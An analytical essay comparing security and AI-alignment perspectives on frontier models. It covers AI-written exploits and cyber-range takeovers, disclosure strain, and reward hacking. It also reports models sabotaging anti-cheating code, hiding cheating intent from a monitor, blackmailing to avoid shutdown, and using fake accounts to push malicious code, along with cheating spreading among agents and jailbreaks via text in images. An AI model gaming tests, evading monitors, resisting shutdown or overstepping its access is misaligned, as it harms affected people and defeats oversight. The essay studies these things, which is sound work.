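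The gap between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it protects people only while exploits remain hard to write. In April, Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at writing them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), a review by the think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

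Willison (2026) wrote the same day that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk. Others objected that outsiders couldn't test it. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes an expert who didn't doubt some of the results but wanted to know under what conditions the model found the flaws and how much people helped.

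Stenberg was offered access to Mythos but never got it, and agreed to let someone else scan curl for him. The results, which arrived on 6 May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg (2026) concluded in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the hype was "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that the model found more problems, or subtler ones, than earlier AI tools had.

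In the same post he wrote that all modern models were good at finding flaws and that any project not using them was leaving its flaws for attackers. Schneier (2026) took a similar position in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Both men disputed Anthropic's claim about one model, not Ptacek's claim about models in general. If they were right, the restriction was less useful than it looked, since attackers could already find plenty of flaws with tools anyone could buy.

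*Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of them found by the AI security company Aisle. Most were presumably already in the code that Mythos had scanned in May. The curl result therefore can't be explained by curl having few flaws left to find, which had been an alternative to concluding that Mythos was no better than its rivals.

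On 11 June 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence that treated discovery and exploitation separately. The review combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some people had called the two models equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos or used tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

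Epoch AI was less sure how much Mythos had improved the discovery of vulnerabilities. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above their 2025 average. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and spending that much on an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos did seem to raise fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it.

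So Stenberg's scepticism about Mythos as a tool for finding bugs and Anthropic's alarm about its use in attacks can both be reasonable. The restriction did not last long in its original form. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

### The AI Security Institute's test networks

Writing an exploit is one step in an attack, and an intruder usually has to chain dozens of steps. To test the ability to do this, Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps. The Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

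Mythos took over this network in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and Hutchins's cost estimate is based on that result. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no earlier model had completed the takeover. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended company. Mythos failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. By June, Epoch AI was citing a newer result from the Institute in which Mythos succeeded on Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

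On 1 December the Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reported results from a hardened network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without help in every completed run, and both did original security research in the process. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, about a fifteenth of Hutchins's lowest estimate for a single Mythos attempt.

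Three conditions made the December attacks easier than a real attack would be. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. A setup error had also given them more initial access than the designers intended, and nobody knows how often they would have succeeded without it. Finally, there were no active defenders, who might have noticed the intrusion and cut off the stolen accounts, and the test did not measure how often that would have worked. Even so, models had gone from sometimes beating a weak network to consistently beating a hardened one in under eight months, and the Institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

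### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use the same models, but they have to fix what the models find. The Reformed Analyst, a security newsletter, replied to Ptacek that companies already had more findings than they could handle. If AI makes the findings accurate, the time staff save on dismissing false ones goes to dealing with real ones, and the queue stays as long as before.

Project Glasswing soon ran into this problem. By late May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic reported that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found 90.6% to be real. But eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* noted that maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and that some had asked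 Anthropic to slow down. Many of the 530 had been reported only recently.

The situation had improved little about three months later. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, and about ten times as many had gone to maintainers without a confirmed fix. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his counts against the ledger. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and he couldn't reconcile the two figures. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

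Unfixed flaws matter most if attackers are likely to find them too. Garrity noticed that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws Anthropic had found before it reported them, so other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws independently. Criminals with similar tools can presumably find them as well.

Fixing the code doesn't protect anyone who keeps running the old version. Staff at a large US power company once asked Stenberg to update a vulnerable copy of curl's library that they had found on a Windows computer. He couldn't, because another application had installed it and only that application's maker could safely replace it. He advised them to find out which application was using it. Ptacek had the same problem in mind when he worried about hospitals and regional banks.

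Defenders can also prove that a whole type of flaw is absent, an option attackers don't have. Such a proof covers every input within its stated limits, not just those somebody tested, and a computer can check each step. These proofs used to take far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude found and patched bugs before it could complete the proof.

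This is the best evidence that cheaper AI labour could help defenders more than attackers in the long run, since an attacker gains nothing by searching for a flaw that a proof has ruled out. But each proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. One shows that test programs built from a library for a particular type of chip can't crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and their input stays below a set size. Stenberg judged that a programming language that prevents memory errors would have avoided 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, so a proof that curl had no memory errors would presumably have missed about 67 of them.

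### Cryptography and the rules of disclosure

The speed of discovery also made the usual 90 days of private disclosure harder to sustain. Carlini and colleagues had warned in February that this period might become unworkable because models were finding so many flaws. On 26 October the curl project asked researchers to report all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public. Stenberg acknowledged that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the publicly reported flaws, but he accepted this because his team was overwhelmed and outsiders might help with the fixes.

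Flaws in cryptography are harder to handle this way, because thousands of products may rely on the same mathematics and replacing it takes years. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers reporting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A panel of outside cryptographers reviewed the results in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. They found that the attack did not break the two main US standards, but they expected it to improve.

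The dispute was over other, unpublished findings about weaknesses in cryptography, which Anthropic and OpenAI had reported to the US government. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the National Security Agency asked both companies in early December to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch to replacements, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

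The companies replied on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The companies followed the old custom in one respect by privately warning somebody who could act. But a government can't write a patch as a vendor could, and 90 days is far too short to replace encryption in banks, phones and power stations. Secrecy also prevents the kind of checking that the lattice papers received. Security researchers who want to see a working exploit before they believe in a flaw have to take the word of two companies and their governments, but publishing an exploit could give every attacker a method that most organisations can't yet defend against.

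*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. The independent rediscoveries in Anthropic's ledger support that concern, though they involved ordinary software bugs, which are much easier to find than new mathematics. If other laboratories are close behind, keeping the findings secret helps only if organisations use the time to replace the weak methods.

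## The alignment view that the model itself may be the threat

Ptacek and Hutchins disagree about how much AI helps attackers, but both assume that a person picks the target. Alignment researchers think a model could also do serious harm while working towards something nobody asked for.

The alignment argument starts with the gap between what developers want and what they can measure and reward. A model may learn to pursue the measurement, or some other aim. If it is capable enough to understand its situation, it has a reason to behave well while people are watching. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and developers may trust it with access that they can't later withdraw. The worst outcome is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

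Many people who have watched a model cheat on a coding test accept the start of this argument but doubt that the model would ever hide a goal.

### Why models cheat on tests

An LLM first learns to predict text. Later, during reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the score often depends on whether the model's code passes a set of tests.

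Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by exploiting how it is scored, for example by writing code that passes the tests without being correct. In a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, a model learned to insert a command that quit the program and reported success before any test could fail.

Developers can write a better test than this one by blocking the quitting trick once they know about it, or by keeping some tests hidden. But nobody has a complete test for "handle my email sensibly". The manager who wanted a signature by Friday will notice the signature long before they notice the leaked price list.

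### Whether cheating becomes an aim

Alignment researchers worry that a model that cheats on one test may learn something more general than a narrow habit and carry it into new situations. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that could see a display of its own payoff, such as a balance or a score. The model kept pursuing the displayed payoff in kinds of task it hadn't trained on, even at the expense of the real task.

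The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught to cheat also misbehaved in other ways. When they had it work on a research project's code, it tried to sabotage the part meant to prevent cheating. The researchers suspected that it had learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. Adding one line to the training instructions that permitted cheating in this case stopped most of the other misbehaviour.

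A security blogger who quoted this explanation from *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) objected that a fix made by prompting is no fix at all. That would be fair if the prompt line were protecting a finished product, because attackers regularly get models to ignore their instructions, but this line changed what the model learned during training. It is still uncomfortable that one sentence made so much difference, since it suggests that developers can't easily predict what a model will learn from being rewarded.

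A better objection is that both teams set out to produce the problem, so they showed that training can give a model a tendency that spreads, but not how often ordinary training does so. "Aim" may also be too strong a word for a tendency that appears when a score is displayed.

### Why a model might behave well in a test

Suppose the email assistant has learned to value closing deals above all else. If it leaks a file during testing, its developers will retrain it and it will close fewer deals, so it can close more by protecting files until it is working for a real company. A model is scheming when it hides its real aims in order to pursue them later, and the same reasoning applies to almost any aim that retraining would remove. But scheming requires a model to have an aim that extends beyond the current task, some understanding of how it is trained, and the ability to tell a test from real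 work.

Models can also learn to conceal their intent without having a long-term plan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

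However, some of the worst recorded behaviour was not hidden from testers. In a test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. A model trying to look harmless is unlikely to have done this during a government evaluation.

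A competent schemer would leave no such record, and here the argument starts to look unfalsifiable. If bad behaviour in a test counts as evidence of misalignment and good behaviour counts for nothing, the claim resembles what Florêncio and colleagues call FUD. But good behaviour does count for something, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let *M* mean that a model has a hidden harmful aim and *G* that it behaves well in the tests. Then

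*P*(*M* | *G*) / *P*(not *M* | *G*) = [*P*(*G* | *M*) / *P*(*G* | not *M*)] × [*P*(*M*) / *P*(not *M*)]

Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model has a hidden aim, and that a model without one passes 99% of the time. If a model with a hidden aim is bad at pretending and passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. If it recognises tests and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.6%. Running more tests of the same kind helps little, because the model would recognise those too.

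The value of a test therefore depends on how well models can detect that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that after the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the tests. Researchers can investigate this by removing the clues that reveal a test and checking whether the models behave worse.

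Awareness of testing can also make a model look worse than it is. In 2025, researchers reported that models in experimental scenarios would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) added four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A model that believes such a scenario is fiction might act as the villain because the story seems to call for one.

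### Dullien's objection to human terms

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher known as Halvar Flake, thinks words like "aim" and "hide" should not be used in this discussion. In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), on his blog ADD / XOR / ROL, he describes an LLM as a function that takes a sequence of words, calculates probabilities for the next word and picks one at random. He compares asking whether an LLM will "wake up" to asking a meteorologist whether a weather simulation will.

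He finds it obvious that an AI agent could become an insider threat, because anything can happen once someone connects a random sequence generator to a command line. He is baffled that people talk as though "the dice you play with had a mind of their own", which he compares to blaming earthquakes on angry gods.

Dullien isn't saying that LLMs are safe. For him, alignment means being able to put a limit on the probability of undesirable output. If *B* is the set of undesirable sequences and *x* is the text the model has received, that probability is

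*P*(*B* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*s* ∈ *B*</sub> *P*(*s* | *x*)

Anyone with access to the model can calculate each term of the sum, but nobody can add up all the terms. Nobody can fully specify *B* either, because people can describe undesirable output only by example. He also notes that someone can search for the input that makes any given undesirable sequence most likely, as attackers do when they write jailbreaks.

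This is a good correction to careless language, and it has the advantage of stating a problem that a mathematician could work on. It does less damage to the argument about testing. If *t* is text that looks like a test and *u* is text that looks like real work, the worry about a model that behaves well only when watched becomes

*P*(*B* | *t*) < *P*(*B* | *u*)

A function can satisfy that inequality without a mind, by learning to respond differently to the two kinds of text, just as it learns to respond differently to French and English.

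Human terms are useful mainly for prediction. Someone who says that the assistant "wants to close deals" is guessing which untested inputs will produce a leak, and Dullien's formula gives no such prediction. The guess may be wrong, and a word borrowed from human psychology can make it sound better supported than it is. In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, a reply to Dullien, the software engineer Sean Goedecke agreed that LLMs map one sequence to another and that human brains are far more complex, but defended describing LLMs in human terms.

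### Cheating among Vaid's agents

Tests could mislead even if no model schemed, because a model that behaves well alone may behave badly alongside other agents. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on this with six commercial models. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked, and about four-fifths of these agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

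Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

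Rejecting cheats did not fully deter later agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer check submissions, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The next agents could still see the cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34% of these agents cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was already marked as accepted in the record.

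The cheating also sometimes carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem that had an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted a cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But on a second problem in those networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

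Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The spread of cheating therefore isn't inevitable, and the rates for gpt-5.6-luna don't reliably predict those for other models.

Vaid thinks the accepted label may act as permission, or the record may simply show agents a method that works. Dullien could explain both without human psychology, since the record is part of the input and changes the probability of what follows. The agents put their cheats in a record that everyone could read, so none of this is scheming. The change in behavior counts against testing models only in isolation, since the same model with the same rule against cheating went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating.

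Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results may not explain OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, even though hundreds of agents there shared a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

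### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers now have to judge the overall risk from evidence like this. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models up to mid-July. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a security practitioner, noted the change.

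Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the case from three separate claims. It says that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without getting caught), that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment Anthropic knows about. The company was less confident about misalignment it had missed, calling a safeguard against it only "somewhat likely" to work.

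METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was also low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

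They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A model's limited ability is a sound reason to expect little harm from it, but that reason weakens as models improve, whereas good safeguards or training might carry over to later models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, covered another part of the same report, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

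The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR says it made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Such ties would be more likely to soften METR's criticism than to produce it, so they are a better reason to question the agreement that risk was low than to question METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods.

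### Misuse, misalignment and Ngo's alternative

Alignment researchers usually divide the dangers of AI into misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which the AI does harm that nobody intended. The security field's tools mostly suit misuse. Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which drew on research he did at OpenAI.

His reason is that misuse changes as AI systems become agents. Someone misusing an agent gives it an order, and the agent then works alone. If a criminal orders an agent to rob a bank, almost everything after the order looks the same as if the agent had come up with the robbery itself.

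Ngo thinks the technical work overlaps too. Monitoring users requires much the same tools as monitoring models. A model that waits for the right moment to change its behaviour is hard to detect for the same reason as a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour planted by an attacker. A message from one model that makes another misbehave is close to a jailbreak written by a machine.

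The distinction also hides differences that matter for policy. People often discuss biological weapons as a misuse problem in which terrorists use an openly released model, which is an argument against releasing such models. But Ngo points out that militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and states would have powerful AI anyway. Someone worried about states might favour open release because it helps defenders. Misalignment varies too, since a rogue model on one server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one deployed throughout a major military.

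He suggests thinking instead about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. He argues that most of the time nobody needs to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

Much of this should be familiar to security people. Rescorla's advice to treat a model as "maximally malicious" also makes the cause unimportant, at least until the damage has stopped. The cause matters a great deal afterwards, because closing the account may be enough if a criminal gave the order, but if the model is at fault, every copy of it has the same fault. Ngo's definition is also narrow. It covers only coalitions that grab for power, so it leaves out an assistant that leaks a price list to get a signature, or an agent that cheats on a faulty test.

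### Evidence about models that don't exist yet

Security practitioners mostly assess products that exist, and when a new version comes out, they test it again.

Alignment researchers fear that testing will fail for scheming. Testers can catch a model that is bad at deceiving them, but their results may not apply to a more capable successor. Once a model is good at deceiving them, good results are hard to interpret, because the model may be safe or may have deceived the testers. The researchers therefore want evidence about such a model before anyone builds it, while people can still decide not to.

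Some of the evidence in Anthropic's report comes from experience with its earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial. Anthropic also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which would weaken both kinds of evidence. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company had gone further in 2025, arguing that its low estimate of sabotage risk for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope.

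Evaluators can also assess models inside the companies that build them, which can reveal problems before a model reaches the public, but only once the model exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

The security field sometimes prepares for machines that nobody has built. Cryptographers developed lattice methods before anyone had a quantum computer powerful enough to break older methods. But they knew which calculations such a computer would speed up, because mathematicians had written the algorithm in the 1990s. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of what a more capable model will do.

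Unless a forecast of a scheming model names a test and an expected result, security researchers have nothing to reproduce, and people with something to sell or a cause to promote can easily exaggerate it. Someone might predict, for example, that the next model will cheat twice as often once researchers remove the signs that it is being tested. If it didn't, the forecaster would have to explain why.

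## What safety, security and red teaming mean in each field

If an alignment researcher predicts that the next model will cheat more when it detects no signs of a test, a security practitioner may ask what the vulnerability is, how severe it is and when the developer will patch it. Alignment researchers have terms that seem to correspond to "vulnerability", "severity" and "patch", but none is an exact match.

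| Security term | Nearest alignment term | Where the pair fails to match |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Failure mode | A vulnerability lets someone break a stated security rule. A failure mode is a way of going wrong, and it needs neither a rule nor anyone to exploit it. |
| Adversary | Misaligned model | An adversary brings its own goals to the system. A misaligned model is part of the system and got its tendencies from the developer's training. |
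| Insider | Schemer | An employer can dismiss an insider, whose colleagues may be loyal. Copies of a scheming model would probably all share its aims. |
| Patch | Retraining | A patch changes known lines of code. Retraining changes behaviour in ways that nobody can fully list. |
| Severity score | Probability of catastrophe | A severity score rates the harm from a known flaw. A probability of catastrophe rates the chance of an extreme harm from causes that may still be unknown. |

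Microsoft's testers have dealt with both patches and retraining. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe an AI video service with an outdated component that let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a crafted file. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. To make its Phi-3 language models safer, Microsoft went through repeated rounds of attack and mitigation, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that such fixes can introduce new risks. They also cite research showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. A customer who hears that a developer has "patched" a jailbreak may think it is gone, when an attacker may only need different wording.

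A severity score and a probability of catastrophe each cover half of a standard calculation in safety engineering. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm. The risk from a hazard *h* is its probability multiplied by its severity:

risk(*h*) = *P*(*h*) × *S*(*h*)

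Suppose leaking the price list would cost the company $50,000, and the email assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any month. The risk is $50 a month. Severity scores are mostly about *S*, the size of the loss, while forecasts of catastrophe are about *P*, its probability, with *S* so large that people rarely state it. A security team that ranked its work by severity alone would put every claim about human extinction first, but if it required a track record for *P*, it would reject them all. Khlaaf calls estimating the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem, so the formula requires *P* but doesn't provide a way to estimate it.

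### Safety as accidents, security as attacks

In *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (October 2023), Thacker complained that "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI red teaming" meant different things to different people, so learners couldn't find what they needed and applicants couldn't tell what a job involved. He made security the overarching term, covering both alignment ("Prevent AI from killing us") and safety, which meant stopping a model from saying harmful things. He also proposed separate names for securing applications, models and the open-source projects that people use to build with them.

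Two years later, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, reversed this in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. They make safety the overarching term and security the part of it that involves an adversary. After defining both terms, they say they will use them interchangeably.

Lin and colleagues put neither word on top. For them, safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks. They explain why intent matters with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. If Alice is worried about noise on the line, she can attach a checksum, CRC(*m*), a short value computed from the message. Bob computes it again from the message he receives, *m*′, and rejects the message if

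CRC(*m*′) ≠ CRC(*m*)

A checksum catches most accidental errors in a message. But an attacker, Eve, can make the same change on purpose and attach a new checksum to match, and Bob will notice nothing. So Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key *k*, written MAC(*m*, *k*), which Eve can't compute without the key.

The distinction is harder to apply to LLMs. If someone talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a bomb, Lin and colleagues class this jailbreak as a security problem because the user did it deliberately. But according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, some experts count jailbreaks under safety. Microsoft's testers recorded both an attacker's technique and a safety harm. In one of their tests, a model that reads images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture.

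Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability depends on what rule it breaks. Almost any security team would call it a vulnerability if it exposed another customer's records, but few would if it produced a rude joke. A user who gets round a developer's content policy hasn't necessarily read anyone's data or gained any access. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) separates "dissentive" risks, whose definition and seriousness people dispute, from "consentive" ones, which everyone agrees are harmful. It classes bomb instructions as dissentive, partly because related information is on Wikipedia, and leaks of private information as consentive. Of the 104 research papers it surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones.

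Many published jailbreaks are somewhere in between. *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 machine learning workshop, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to whether the jailbreaks they found mattered for real safety problems. Intent is also a poor guide to how bad the result is. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content from a chatbot is probably worse when the user gets it by accident than when the user works to get it.

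The second test case is the assistant that sent out the price list to get a signature by Friday. Nobody attacked it, so by Lin and colleagues' definition this is a safety failure. But the company lost confidentiality, which Lin and colleagues list among the things that security preserves against adversaries. Ghosh and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying harm regardless of its cause. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment.

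Misuse by a paying customer is the hardest case to classify as safety or security. If someone with a valid account asks a model to write fake invoices and it complies, the harm is deliberate rather than accidental, but the customer hasn't broken into anything or tricked the model. Lin and colleagues define security as resilience to attacks on an AI system's "data, algorithms, or operations", and this customer attacked none of them. But elsewhere in the paper they count deliberate misuse as a security matter. They acknowledge that the *International AI Safety Report*, a review led by Yoshua Bengio, puts malicious use under safety.

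Khlaaf separates safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety protects the world from the system, and security protects the system from the world. By this definition, the fake invoices and the unprompted leak are safety failures. Planted text that hijacks an assistant is a security failure, and it causes a safety failure if the assistant goes on to harm someone. This distinction handles the three cases better than intent does, because an investigator can usually see who was harmed before finding out what anyone intended. But it also makes a criminal who extorts money with Claude's help a safety problem, which would surprise most security people. Intent is still the better guide to choosing a defence, as the example of Alice's key shows.

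### What "safety" and "red teaming" promise

Khlaaf also objects to the way AI developers use "safety" to mean alignment. In engineering, a requirement states what a system should do, and Khlaaf considers alignment a kind of requirement because it concerns whether a system does what people want. A safety requirement limits the harm the system may cause while doing it. For example, a self-driving car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. It could do so and still break the matching safety requirement, which forbids it to cross into a lane if another driver, travelling at a legal speed, would then have to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

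Many alignment researchers would reply that they already account for this harm, since what people want includes keeping the price list private. Khlaaf answers that even well-meant goals need a separate assessment of what could go wrong. That seems right for an email assistant, but it is a weaker answer to researchers who worry about a model that could get around whatever safety limits the assessment produced.

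In the 1960s, the US military used "red team" for people who played the Soviet Union against a "blue team" representing the United States. In security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. According to Khlaaf, AI developers use "red teaming" to mean searching a model for harmful outputs and then updating it. Nobody plays the defenders, so the exercise provides little evidence of how well they would do. Khlaaf suggests that "boundary or stress testing" is probably the right name.

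The name matters because customers and regulators may assume that the work is as rigorous as the name implies. Engineers of safety-critical systems list the hazards, decide how much risk is tolerable, and add safety functions with a target probability of failing when needed. Searching for bad outputs doesn't produce that probability. Khlaaf proposes beginning with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work. A self-driving car may be safe on a highway in clear weather but not on city streets, and aviation regulators certify a particular design rather than aircraft in general. On this view, evaluators might be able to judge whether a chatbot is safe for a specific use, such as summarising patient records, but not whether it is safe in general.

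Companies that sell one model for thousands of uses would find this very hard. Khlaaf concedes that many engineering methods don't yet transfer to machine learning, because the design of a model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

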